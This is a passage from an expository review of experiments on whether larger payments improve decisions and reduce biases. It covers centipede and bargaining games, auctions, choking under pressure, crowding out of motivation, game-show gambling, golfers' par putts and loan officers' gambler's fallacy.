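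First players stopped immediately in only 20 of 281 games, or 7 per cent. When McKelvey and Palfrey multiplied the payoffs by four, first players did so in 15 of 100 games. This is a small move towards equilibrium, and the high-payoff games all came from a single session.

A first player who predicted these opponents well also had good reason to pass instead of stopping immediately, at either level of pay. In the ordinary version, when the first player passed, the second player stopped on the next move only 38 per cent of the time. A first player who passed once and planned to stop on the third move would have earned an average of about $1.06, compared with 40 cents for stopping at once. With the larger payoffs, the same plan would have earned about $3.96, compared with $1.60.

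Rapoport, Stein and colleagues (2003) found a stronger effect of stakes in *Equilibrium Play and Adaptive Learning in a Three-Person Centipede Game*. Three players took turns, playing many rounds with changing partners. Players began stopping earlier and play moved towards equilibrium when the payoffs were very large, but not when they were much smaller.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differed in the number of players and the amount of practice as well as the stakes. Repetition probably matters a great deal. If some players start stopping earlier, their opponents do better by stopping earlier too, and games can end closer and closer to the first move. Large stakes may speed this up because a player who passes once too often loses more money.

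Ordinary increases in pay did not bring play closer to equilibrium in bargaining games that also require backward reasoning. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe an experiment by Neelin and colleagues (1988) in which players alternated offers over several rounds. The average offer was 34 per cent whether players were dividing $5 or $15. Players rejected 26 per cent of offers when dividing $5 and 30 per cent when dividing $15.

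In signalling games, a player's actions can reveal something they would rather hide. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) studied one such game with Chinese students and factory managers in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*. One player ran a firm and knew how productive it was. The other, a planner, saw only the firm's output and then set its target. A productive firm that produced a lot revealed that it was productive and got a tougher target. It could avoid this by producing as little as an unproductive firm would. In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds of firm produce the same amount.

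Camerer and Hogarth report that participants learned some features of the pooling equilibrium faster when the instructions referred to production and quotas instead of using abstract labels. They also credit Cooper and colleagues with suggesting that higher pay can substitute for learning in games where people have a lot to learn. If so, larger payments may help people reach the same final strategy sooner.

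Players in coordination games have to guess which of several equilibria the other player has in mind. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes of such games in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*. Two players separately chose from the same options and earned money only if their choices matched. One option had a label that made it stand out. When both players earned the same amount from any match, higher stakes led more of them to choose that option, so they coordinated more often. When each player preferred a different match, higher stakes made no difference.

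Conflict can cancel the effect of higher pay. Suppose one match pays you $6 and me $5, the other pays you $5 and me $6, and a mismatch pays nothing. If neither of us can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which we each choose our own favourite with probability 6/11, and we match just under half the time. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, because we each have more reason to want a match but also more reason to hold out for our own favourite.

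### Pay and practice in auctions

Auction experiments can directly compare the effects of higher pay and more practice. Smith and Walker ran first-price auctions in which they multiplied the usual payoffs by 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20. At the top rate, a bidder who followed the prediction for people who care only about expected earnings could make up to $250.

In the auctions discussed earlier under flat payoffs, higher pay made bids less scattered but did not correct overbidding. Overbidding can be measured by the slope of a person's bids, which is how much more they bid for each extra dollar the object is worth to them. With four bidders, the predicted slope is 0.75, and people who overbid have a steeper one. The slope would have fallen if higher pay had corrected overbidding, but it rose slightly, though not significantly.

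The overbidding wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a cautious person may prefer to bid high to make winning more likely. Smith and Walker interpreted it as consistent with risk aversion. On that view, the larger payments removed careless bids and left bidders closer to their own preferred strategy, which differed from the one the simplest theory prescribed.

List and Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Bidding Behavior and Decision Costs in Field Experiments*, sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards in sealed-bid auctions outside the laboratory. Bidders showed more of the strategic behaviour that theory predicts when the cards were worth $70 than when they were worth $3. This is some of the better evidence that higher stakes improve strategic play, although people who bid on expensive cards may differ from those who bid on cheap ones. Bidders with more experience of card auctions also behaved more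 strategically.

Practice often seems to have as much effect as a large pay rise. In Smith and Walker's auctions, one earlier session had the same effect as a tenfold or twentyfold increase, depending on which of the two conflicting figures is right. For committee experiments like Fiorina and Plott's, Camerer and Hogarth cite work by McKelvey and Ordeshook (1988) in which experience had about the same effect as multiplying pay by a hundred. Camerer and Hogarth's own guess is that, in experiments in general, experience has the same effect as only doubling or tripling pay.

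Pay and practice can also substitute for each other. In experimental commodity markets, Jamal and Sunder (1991) found that performance pay made prices less variable when the traders were new to the task but had little effect when they were experienced. A study of beginners may therefore exaggerate how much stakes affect people who make the same decision every week.

However, what people learn from practice can fail to carry over to a new situation. Kagel and Levin (1986) held auctions for objects that were worth the same to every bidder, though nobody knew exactly how much. The winner of this kind of auction tends to be whoever overestimated the value most, so people who bid close to their own estimates often lose money. Groups of three gradually learned to bid less. But when the experimenters increased the groups to six, the experienced bidders raised their bids. They should have lowered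 them, because the highest of six estimates is even more likely to be too high.

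## When does higher pay make performance worse?

Pay lowered average performance in nine of the studies Camerer and Hogarth reviewed. They expected many of these nine to be controversial and urged other researchers to replicate them. Pay might lower performance by making people too nervous, by making them work harder at an unsuitable method, or by weakening some other reason they had for trying.

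### Choking under pressure

Psychologists call it choking under pressure when people do worse because more depends on the result. The best-known experiment on whether large payments cause choking is in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009). In late 2002, local assistants tested 87 residents of a rural Indian town, one at a time, on six games. A random draw gave each person a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Players won the whole prize for a "very good" score, half for a "good" score, and nothing for less.

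People in rural India spent an average of 495 rupees a month, so the largest prize for a single game was worth most of a month's spending. All six together were worth nearly five months' spending. Even the smallest prizes added up to about a day and a half's spending. The table shows the percentage of the possible winnings that players earned:

| Game | What the player had to do | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
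|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | Fit nine quarter-circles into a frame | 27 | 38 | 5 |
| Simon | Repeat a sequence of coloured lights | 48 | 47 | 24 |
| Recall | Remember the last three digits of a list | 54 | 55 | 40 |
| Labyrinth | Steer a ball past holes | 43 | 27 | 16 |
| Dart Ball | Throw balls at a target | 18 | 32 | 22 |
| Roll-Up | Move a ball along two rods | 23 | 22 | 10 |
| All six | | 35 | 37 | 20 |

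Ariely and colleagues found that raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made almost no difference overall, but raising it to 400 nearly halved the share of the prize money that players won. Compared with the two smaller prizes combined, the fall was significant in the games Packing Quarters, Simon and Labyrinth. At Dart Ball, people did slightly better for 400 rupees than for 4.

The prize thresholds exaggerate some of these falls in performance. In the recall game, players averaged 4.9 correct attempts out of 14 when playing for 4 rupees and 4.6 when playing for 400. But the proportion who got the six correct attempts required for the full prize fell from 43 to 21 per cent.

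A second experiment, with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared mental and mechanical work, with four minutes for each task. In the mental task, students looked at tables of 12 numbers and tried to find the two that added up to 10. They earned nothing for solving fewer than ten tables, $15 for ten, and up to $30 for more. In the mechanical task, they pressed two keys alternately and earned $15 for 600 alternations and more for a higher score. After an unpaid practice round, each student did both tasks at these rates and at rates ten times higher. At the higher rates, students earned a larger share of the possible money for pressing keys but a smaller share for adding (*p* = 0.014).

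Pressure can also come from an audience. In Chicago, 39 students earned 33 cents for each anagram they solved, sometimes in private and sometimes standing in front of the group. On average, they solved 1.16 out of three in private and 0.67 in public. The pay was the same, so money cannot explain the difference. This suggests caution about the Indian results, because people there played for a month's spending with an assistant present. The same prize might have worried them less if they had been alone.

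### Why would a large prize disrupt performance?

A large prize might distract people by taking up attention they need for the task. It might make them self-conscious, so they try to control movements that are normally automatic. Or it might raise their arousal (alertness and excitement) beyond the point where it helps. This last idea goes back to a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, in which animals learned to avoid electric shocks fastest when the shocks were medium strength.

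The MIT results don't fit the self-consciousness explanation well, because performance improved on key-pressing, the more automatic task. Distraction is a better explanation, since adding takes more attention. Excess arousal could also explain the results if it takes more arousal to impair performance on a simple task. *Choking on the Money* (2009) favours the arousal explanation for another task, in which people chased a reward through a computerised maze. They caught the more valuable reward less often, and their failures correlated with greater activity in a part of the midbrain associated with motivation.

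If arousal first helps and then harms, performance should rise with pay before it falls. The Indian experiment found the fall but no clear rise, perhaps because 4 rupees was already enough to make people try their best. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* notes that most studies have compared only two conditions, pressure and no pressure, which cannot reveal a rise followed by a fall. Some studies of monetary incentives have found this pattern and others haven't.

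### How well has choking replicated?

In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, Macera (2025) ran a closer test of the MIT adding task, giving it to 144 students in Chile at two rates of pay, one ten times the other. At the higher rate they could earn about $300, half of a typical month's tuition. They solved an average of 6.2 tables at the lower rate and 5.8 at the higher, a fall of 6 per cent that was not statistically significant. Given the standard error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 14 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent.

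As at MIT, students in Chile earned nothing if they solved fewer than ten tables. Only 16 per cent reached ten at the lower rate of pay and 12.5 per cent at the higher. Most of the others were so far below the threshold that solving one more table would have earned them nothing at either rate.

Half of the students solved fewer tables when the pay was higher, and 40 per cent solved more. Macera interprets this as evidence that people respond to large rewards in opposite ways. But people's scores vary from one four-minute round to the next even if nothing changes. Without two rounds at the same pay rate, we can't tell how much of the split is due to pay.

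Practice seems to have removed the harm. Macera let another 65 students practise for up to 20 minutes, and they solved 9 per cent more tables for the higher pay than for the lower. Students who answered an advertisement asking "Are you fast at adding up numbers?" solved 12 per cent more for the higher pay. The practice result is stronger evidence, because Macera chose at random who could practise, whereas people who answer such an advertisement may differ from others in many ways.

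In *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020) gave 149 participants in Denmark the same adding task and anagrams. They paid 2 or 10 Danish crowns per solution, and the highest earner received 470 crowns (about €63). Participants solved 22.5 problems on average. Those paid 10 crowns solved about two more than those paid 2, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.12).

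Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz also reanalysed the MIT data and found a correlation of 0.35 between lower pay and solving more tables. In their own data, higher pay went with solving more tables, with a correlation of 0.13, and the sample was large enough to make a fall in performance like the one at MIT very unlikely. However, the Danish participants had much less reason to be nervous. They were playing for smaller sums, and because every solution earned something, one lapse couldn't cost them the whole payment.

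Professional athletes also appear to choke. Camerer and Hogarth mention that basketball players make a significantly lower percentage of their free throws in playoff games than in regular-season games, and Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz cite studies with similar findings in golf, tennis and biathlon. Even if practice protects people from choking when they add numbers, it evidently doesn't always protect athletes. But important matches also bring bigger audiences and more prestige, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of money.

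### Working harder at the wrong method

Trying harder can make even a calm person do worse if it leads them away from a good method. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from the grades of 20 students which ones had won honours. According to Camerer and Hogarth, some participants also received a simple formula that was right 70 per cent of the time, and a warning that it was hard to beat. Those with no money at stake generally used the formula and got 66 per cent right, while those who could earn 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63 per cent right.

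A short calculation shows how little they had to depart from the formula to get these results. Suppose people overrule it in a fraction *f* of cases and are no good at spotting its mistakes. They are then right in only 30 per cent of the cases where they overrule it, so their accuracy is

0.70(1 − *f*) + 0.30*f* = 0.70 − 0.40*f*.

Accuracy of 66 per cent implies that participants overruled the formula in two cases out of 20, and 63 per cent implies three and a half. The difference in accuracy is about half a correct prediction, worth 6 cents. The paid group would have earned only 14 cents more by always following the formula, so this is another case where mistakes cost people very little.

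Following the formula is like always betting on the likelier light in a probability-matching experiment, because in both tasks people do best if they accept that they will sometimes be wrong. Higher pay made people bet on the likelier light more often, but here it seems to have made them use the formula less. One possible reason is that flashing lights give people little to reason about, while people who see a student's grades can easily think they have found an exception to the formula.

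Camerer and Hogarth report that Ashton (1990) found the same effect when people predicted bond ratings. They link this effect to a review of nearly a hundred field studies, in which experts in fields such as medicine and law often predicted less accurately than simple formulas. Those studies did not compare different levels of pay, so they show that abandoning a formula can make predictions less accurate, but not that higher pay leads people to abandon one.

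Pay can also lead people to experiment too much. In *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991), participants learned a repeated decision task under rules that punished errors lightly or severely. Camerer and Hogarth report that when the penalties were severe, incentives made people experiment more, which lowered their overall performance. Someone who expects to face the same task for years may be right to lose money at first while learning how it works, but a study that ends after an hour measures only the loss.

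Problems that require an unusual idea are another example. Suppose you have jugs that hold 20, 59 and 4 litres and need exactly 31 litres of water. You can fill the 59-litre jug, then pour out enough to fill the 20-litre jug once and the 4-litre jug twice (59 − 20 − 4 − 4 = 31). After several problems with the same solution, you get jugs of 24, 60 and 5 litres and need 19 litres. The familiar method gives 26. You can get 19 by filling the 24-litre jug and pouring off 5, but people used to the longer method often miss this.

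Camerer and Hogarth cite McGraw and McCullers (1979) and Glucksberg (1962), who found that people took longer to solve some problems when they were paid. Glucksberg's participants had to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of drawing pins. The solution is to empty the box and pin it to the wall as a shelf. Participants who could win money were slower than those who could not when the pins were in the box, which meant people had to stop thinking of it as a container. They were faster when the pins lay beside an empty box, which made the solution easier to see.

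The same prize helped with the easier version, so nervousness is less likely to be the whole problem, though it could still do more harm on harder problems. The Indian experiment doesn't separate the two explanations either. In Packing Quarters, eight pieces fit easily, but the ninth fits only if the player arranges them in a particular way. None of the 29 people playing for 400 rupees solved it within two minutes, compared with 17 of the 58 playing for less. The people playing for 400 rupees may have been too nervous to think, or they may have kept trying to force the last piece into an arrangement that could never work.

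### When a small payment is worse than none

People often try hard because they enjoy a task, want to do well or believe in a cause. Psychologists call enjoyment and pride in the task itself intrinsic motivation, and they say that pay crowds it out if the offer of money weakens it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, tested whether this could make performance worse while people were still being paid. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test. Everyone received 60 shekels for taking part. On top of that, each of four groups of 40 had a different bonus:

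| Bonus per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

The smallest bonus lowered the average score by about five points compared with no bonus, though the evidence for a difference was weak (*p* = 0.09). The two larger bonuses produced significantly higher scores than the smallest, and tripling the bonus from 1 to 3 shekels made no difference. So the experiment doesn't support the idea that large bonuses do harm.

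The individual scores suggest that the 0.1-shekel bonus made some students give up. Eight students offered that bonus got no questions right, compared with four who were offered no bonus and none in the better-paid groups. Without the students who scored zero, the gap in average score between the 0.1-shekel and no-bonus groups shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.7, so about half of it comes from students who apparently didn't try.

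Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern among Israeli high-school pupils who collected donations door to door in pairs. The 30 unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs who were paid a sum equal to 1 per cent of their collection averaged 154, and pairs who were paid 10 per cent averaged 219. Nine of the pairs on 1 per cent collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. Again, the difference between no pay and the smallest payment was only weakly significant (*p* = 0.10).

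Gneezy and Rustichini think that offering money changed how people understood the situation. A student who has agreed to take a test for a fixed fee may feel obliged to do it properly, but one who is told that each answer earns 3 cents may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The students with no bonus also received 60 shekels, so the change was from a flat payment to performance pay.

Most people choosing how to pay someone else did not anticipate this effect. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 students 1 shekel for each correct answer a partner gave, and asked whether they wanted to give the partner 0.1 shekels of each as a bonus. Forty-six did. At the average scores, a student would have earned 20.8 shekels after paying the bonus, compared with 28.4 shekels without offering one.

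Later tests have not shown that small payments generally worsen performance. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz describe a German experiment by Pokorny (2008) that used a similar test and paid 0, 1, 5 or 50 cents for each correct answer. Participants paid a very low rate scored better than those paid no bonus, the reverse of the result in Haifa, and better than those paid the highest rate. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) found no significant difference between any of their groups. Participants got about 18 out of 27 questions right whether they earned nothing, 1 cent or €1 for each correct answer, and removing the fee for taking part did not noticeably lower their scores either.

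Differences between people also tend to be larger than the effects of pay. In Rydval and Ortmann's analysis of the Haifa data, quoted by the research blog Decision Science News, the biggest gap between any two groups' median scores was 13 points, between the students paid 0.1 shekels and those paid 1 shekel. Among the students paid 1 shekel, those a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking were also 13 points apart.

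Much of the older research on crowding out studied what happens after payment stops. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a 1971 experiment in which Edward Deci paid one group of students for solving puzzles and then left them free to continue without pay. These students then spent less time on the puzzles than students who had never been paid. Such after-effects could distort an experiment on stakes if participants answer paid questions before unpaid ones. The Nairobi experiment avoided this problem because everyone first answered the questions without a bonus.

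### Could higher pay make cognitive biases worse?

Most of these experiments measured skill, memory or persistence, and the harm may not carry over to problems that people get wrong for other reasons. In India and at MIT, people had only a few minutes or attempts, so a brief lapse in concentration could make them lose the prize. Someone answering a question about probability can usually read it again. That may be why Enke and colleagues found no significant harm on their bias tasks in Nairobi, even with more than a month's income at stake.

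Pressure strengthens a bias only if it pushes people towards the tempting wrong answer, rather than just making their answers more erratic. In Nairobi, people gave the tempting answer to the CRT questions less often when the bonus was larger. A fairer test of choking would combine the large bonus with a strict time limit, since people who can take longer may be able to make up for their nerves.

The insight problems look more like the CRT, because both require people to give up their first idea. But someone who has measured out the wrong amount of water knows they haven't finished, and a bonus may just make them persist with the same method. People who give the tempting answer on the CRT think they have finished, so a bonus that makes them check can only help.

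Crowding out is also less likely to matter for a few short questions than for a 45-minute test or an afternoon of knocking on doors. Ordinary laboratory payments have slightly improved average performance on conjunction fallacy questions and the CRT, so they don't seem to discourage people much on these tasks. Gneezy warns that complicated payment rules can also make answers worse by confusing people, but that harm comes from the rule rather than the amount at stake.

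The experiment by Arkes and colleagues is the most relevant to bias, because its participants made a recognisable error in trusting their own impressions over a more accurate statistical formula. Repeating it with a much larger bonus, such as $10 per prediction, would help to show why they did so. If people overrule the formula because they are trying harder, the larger bonus should make them do it more often. If they overrule it because a mistake in the original experiment cost only a few cents, the larger bonus should make them follow the formula again.

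## Do biases persist where people face large sums outside the laboratory?

Someone choosing a mortgage can spend weeks on it, ask a broker, use an online calculator or copy a careful friend. Experiments give people little chance to build their knowledge and skills, so the results may understate the effect of money over a career. Camerer and Hogarth cite research suggesting that it takes ten years or 10,000 hours of practice to become expert at a difficult task, and people are more likely to practise that much if it pays.

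Money can also change who makes the decisions. Traders who keep losing money may go broke or find other work, so those who remain should trade better than a random sample of students. Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, report that critics of bias research expect competition, large stakes and experience to eliminate biases.

Learning, advice and competition do not always remove biases. People need feedback to learn, and someone who chooses a pension may not see the result for thirty years. An adviser may share the client's bias or profit from it. Competition removes people whose overall results are poor, so a bias can survive if everyone in a profession has it, or if it affects results little compared with differences in skill.

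If a bias appears when people are playing for €400,000, large sums don't always remove it. The money may still have reduced it, but we would need to compare similar decisions at lower stakes to find out. Enke and colleagues point out that studies of game shows and real markets generally don't make this comparison carefully.

### Gambling for hundreds of thousands of euros

In the Dutch version of the television game Deal or No Deal, a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain sums from one cent to €5 million. The contestant then opens six others, which rules out the sums inside them. A banker then offers to buy the contestant's case. The contestant can accept and go home, or refuse, open more cases and get a new offer. The game needs almost no skill, and a scoreboard shows which prizes remain.

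Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied 151 game-show contestants. The average prize in the briefcases was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €100,000 in the United States and €25,000 in Germany. They compared the contestants' choices with expected utility theory as economists usually apply it, under which a choice should depend on the offer and the remaining prizes, not on the luck that led to them.

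Luck clearly affected the risks contestants took. A Dutch contestant called Frank had prizes worth an average of €102,006 left until he opened the case containing €500,000, which cut the average to €2,508. He then refused an offer of €2,400 and, in the next round, one that was higher than the average remaining prize. In the last round he turned down a certain €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, worth €5,005 on average, and won €10.

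Very lucky contestants could be just as willing to take risks. Susanne, a contestant in Germany, had two possible prizes left, €100,000 and €150,000. She turned down a certain €125,000, exactly the average of the two, and won €150,000.

To see whether this was typical, Post and colleagues sorted decisions by how lucky the contestant had been so far. They also ran the Dutch game in a classroom, with students playing for a ten-thousandth of the television prizes. The percentages of offers that people accepted were:

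| Version | After bad luck | Neutral | After good luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch television, average prize about €400,000 | 14 | 31 | 25 |
| Classroom, average prize about €40 | 3 | 21 | 19 |

Both lucky and unlucky contestants accepted fewer offers than those in the neutral group, and this pattern appeared in all three countries. Lower stakes could explain the unlucky contestants' choices, because people are usually less cautious with smaller sums. But they can't explain the choices of lucky contestants, who had more at stake.

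Post and colleagues explain this risk-taking with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If Frank still thinks of himself as playing for €100,000, then €6,000 feels like a loss, and he gambles to get back to where he was. A model of this kind correctly predicted 85 per cent of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76 per cent for expected utility. The comparison somewhat favours prospect theory, because its model had more adjustable parameters. Post and colleagues did not reject expected utility outright, because an unusual utility function that depended on earlier outcomes might also fit.

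The classroom games provide the low-stakes comparison that most such studies lack. Bad luck lowered the acceptance rate by 17 percentage points on television and by 18 in the classroom, so the effect persisted with prizes 10,000 times larger. The larger prizes may have weakened it, because the rate fell proportionally less on television, from 31 to 14 per cent, than in the classroom, from 21 to 3 per cent. However, the students and television contestants were different people in different settings, and these percentages do not adjust for the exact offers each person faced.

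A second classroom experiment, with an average prize of about €400, is easier to compare with the first because the students came from the same university and played by the same rules. The stakes were ten times as high, but the students stopped in the same round on average (6.9) as those in the first experiment, and the highest offer they refused was still about 82 per cent of the average remaining prize. Each experiment had only 40 games, too few to rule out a modest effect.

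### Professional golfers and par

Each hole on a golf course has a "par", the number of strokes a professional is expected to need. One stroke fewer is a birdie, and one more is a bogey. But in most professional tournaments, only the total over 72 holes counts. Making a putt saves one stroke whether it is for birdie or for par, so a golfer should try equally hard at both.

Pope and Schweitzer compared putts for par with putts for birdie (one stroke under par), using laser measurements of 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers on the main American tour. The average tournament in 2008 had about $5 million in prizes, and the winner typically took 18 per cent, or about $900,000. From the same distance, golfers holed birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than par putts. Pope and Schweitzer attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They argue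 that golfers see a bogey (one stroke over par) as a loss, and so concentrate harder on par putts to avoid one.

The gap is small for any one putt, but it adds up. A golfer who attempts a birdie putt on 12 of the 18 holes will attempt 48 in a four-round tournament. Making 2 per cent fewer of them adds about one stroke to the golfer's score.

A golfer putting for par has often already putted on that green and seen how the ball rolls, which could also explain the gap. Pope and Schweitzer adjusted for earlier putts and for the ball's position. They also compared 2,828 pairs of putts taken within an inch of each other on the same hole and day, and golfers made 88.0 per cent of the par putts and 83.5 per cent of the birdie putts. But golfers can also learn from watching a short shot land on the green. When Pope and Schweitzer looked only at putts that followed long shots, or adjusted for the length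 of the shot, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points but was still statistically significant. Learning may therefore account for much of the original difference.

The organisers of the US Open changed one hole at each of two courses from a par 5 to a par 4 without fundamentally altering it. Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, found that players took fewer strokes when the hole was called a par 4. An article from the University of Denver, where both work, puts the difference at up to 0.187 strokes on one hole and 0.220 on the other. Knowledge of the green is a less likely explanation here because each hole stayed essentially the same, but the comparison covers only two holes and is between tournaments in different years.

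These studies show that the world's best golfers respond to a number that shouldn't matter, despite years of practice and fierce competition. They don't show that prize money has no effect on the bias. Pope and Schweitzer's own model suggests how it might. In the model, golfers concentrate until a little more effort is no longer worth the strain, and saving a stroke is worth λ times as much to them when it avoids a loss. Suppose that effort *e* reduces the chance of a careless miss to *k* exp(−*ae*), that each unit of effort costs *c*, and that a stroke is worth *S*. The chance of a careless miss is then *c*/(*aS*) on a birdie putt and *c*/(*a*λ*S*) on a par putt, which leaves a gap of

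(*c*/*aS*)(1 − 1/λ).

If golfers are loss averse (λ > 1), higher stakes never quite eliminate the gap, but making every stroke worth ten times as much would cut it to a tenth. The gap could therefore be much larger among golfers playing for less money than those Pope and Schweitzer studied.

The gap did shrink during tournaments, from 4.6 points in the first round to 2.1 in the last among golfers who played all four. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that by the last round golfers think less about par and more about their rivals' scores. The prize money feels closer by then, which might narrow the gap too, but a stroke counts equally towards the total in every round.

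### Paying loan officers to be accurate

Varying the pay of people doing the same job is a better way to measure how money affects a bias. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses an experiment of this kind, which Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran with loan officers from Indian banks. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random sequence will soon even itself out, so that a coin is "due" to land tails after several heads. A loan officer who believes this may expect a bad application after a good one and look for reasons to reject it.

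The officers had about ten years' banking experience on average. In each session they judged six real applications from the past, in random order. The experimenters knew which loans had turned out well, and told the officers that about two-thirds of the pool were good. The officers also knew that their decisions would affect their own pay but not whether anyone got a loan. The experimenters randomly assigned each session to one of three pay schemes, with these payments in rupees:

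| Scheme | Approving a good loan | Approving a bad loan | Rejecting a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval pay | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy pay | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy pay with a penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the first scheme "flat", although officers earned more by approving more loans. The scheme gave them no financial reason to be accurate. They may still have cared about accuracy, since they received a document stating how often they had been right and their banks might ask to see it.

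If officers judged each application on its merits, approving one should not affect the next decision. The table below shows, in percentage points, how much less likely officers were to approve a loan after approving the previous one. "Moderate" officers approved between 30 and 70 per cent of loans in their other sessions.

| Scheme | All officers | Moderate officers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pay | 8.1 | 22.5 |
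| Accuracy pay | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy pay with a penalty | −1.0 | 5.3 |

Paying for accuracy removed most of the bias. The differences between the schemes were statistically significant among moderate officers (*p* = 0.04), but the evidence was weaker for all officers together (*p* = 0.07). Adding the penalty made no further difference, much as introducing performance pay in the laboratory often matters more than increasing it. But the estimates for the penalty scheme are imprecise. For moderate officers, they are compatible with anything from a bias of about 14 points to a small bias in the opposite direction.

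The experimenters set the pay at about one and a half times the median participant's hourly wage, which is not a large sum. So the study shows that experienced professionals alternate less when ordinary sums depend on accuracy, but it doesn't show how they would behave with a month's salary at stake.

The officers' decisions were also no more accurate overall. They were right 66 per cent of the time with approval pay and 64 per cent with either kind of accuracy pay. This is partly because approving every loan would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, and officers on approval pay approved 81 per cent. A better measure is the gap between their approval rates for good and bad loans, which was 14 percentage points with approval pay, 16 with accuracy pay and 20 with the penalty. Accuracy pay may therefore have helped them tell good loans from bad, but not by much. Chen and colleagues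 estimate that even with approval pay, alternation changed only 2.6 per cent of decisions across all officers and 9 per cent of those by moderate officers, so removing it could not have improved overall accuracy much.

Another concern is that alternating could have been sensible. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the chance that the next loan was good was three in five after a good loan and four in five after a bad one. But nobody told the officers this, and any who worked it out would have had most reason to use it when they were paid for accuracy. They alternated most when their pay didn't depend on accuracy.

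It is less certain that a false belief about chance was the cause. An officer on approval pay might approve nearly every loan for the money but reject one now and then to look conscientious, then feel free to approve the next. This would also produce alternation, and accuracy pay would remove the reason for it. Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish the gambler's fallacy from such personal quotas by looking at the order of the previous two decisions, but they had too little loan data to tell them apart.

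### Less bias without better beliefs

Even if the gambler's fallacy was the cause, better-paid officers may still have believed in it. Chen and colleagues point out that people who study a case more closely rely less on their earlier expectations, sensible or not.

For example, suppose an officer should start with odds of two to one that a loan is good, but lowers them to 1.5 to one after approving the previous loan. The officer skims the file and finds mildly bad signs, which multiply the odds by 0.6. The correct odds are now 1.2 to one, which favour approval, but the officer's are 0.9 to one, so they reject the loan. If they had read the file closely and found strong evidence in the loan's favour, which multiplied the odds by three, the correct odds would have been six to one and the officer's 4.5 to one. The officer would have approved the loan either way, so the same mistaken belief changes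 the decision only when the evidence is weak.

Two other results fit this explanation. Officers who spent longer on a file alternated less, although nobody assigned them to spend longer. Chen and colleagues also studied about 1.5 million decisions by American baseball umpires, who call a "strike" when they judge that a pitch passed through a zone in front of the batter. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike. When one call directly followed another, the effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones.

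Umpires' bias was slightly stronger at moments that mattered more to the result of the game. But their pay didn't change at those moments, and the extra pressure might have offset any extra care.

Chen and colleagues' third group, American asylum judges, also made important decisions for fixed pay. When cases where judges nearly always decided the same way were excluded, judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had just granted it to someone else. An applicant who was refused might face prison or death, but the judge earned the same salary and no bonus, and so had no stakes in this report's sense of the word. The result shows that even very important decisions can be biased, but it does not show how paying the person who makes them affects that bias.

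### What experience can teach

The judges improved with experience. Those with less than about eight years on the bench were 4.8 points less likely to grant asylum after a previous grant, compared with 1.6 points for more experienced judges. The more experienced judges might have been better from the start, but Chen and colleagues also compared the same judges earlier and later in their careers and found that the bias fell by 4.6 points. Again, the judges may have learned to read cases better without learning anything about chance.

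The best-known evidence that experience removes a bias concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more highly once they own it. In an experiment published in 2003, the economist John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectable items and offered to swap it for the other. Because List assigned the items at random, about half of the people should have wanted to swap if ownership made no difference. Ordinary visitors swapped much less often, while close to half of the dealers and the visitors who traded frequently did so.

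Everyone was offered the same items, so larger stakes do not explain the difference. Selection might explain it, because people who hate parting with their possessions are unlikely to become dealers. List argued that trading experience was itself an important cause.

In 2010 Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard asked what traders learn from that experience. They thought people might hold on to what they have because they are wary of trading, not because they value the object more. In their experiment, some participants had to exchange their goods in several practice rounds, while others could choose whether to. When both groups were later free to keep or swap an item, those who had been forced to trade no longer showed any reluctance, even though their practice had been short. List's frequent traders seemed to need years of trading to lose the same reluctance.

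This also suggests why the people most wary of trading may not learn from a market. They avoid trading, so they never find out that it is usually harmless. Raising the value of the goods might not help, because it would increase the possible loss from a bad trade as well as the possible gain from a good one.

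## When must an experiment pay its participants?

Economics journals rarely publish experiments in which participants had nothing at stake, while psychology journals often do. Hertwig and Ortmann surveyed 40 experimental economists and 26 psychologists who study judgement and decisions. On average, the economists said they used performance pay in 97% of their experiments, and the psychologists in 29%.

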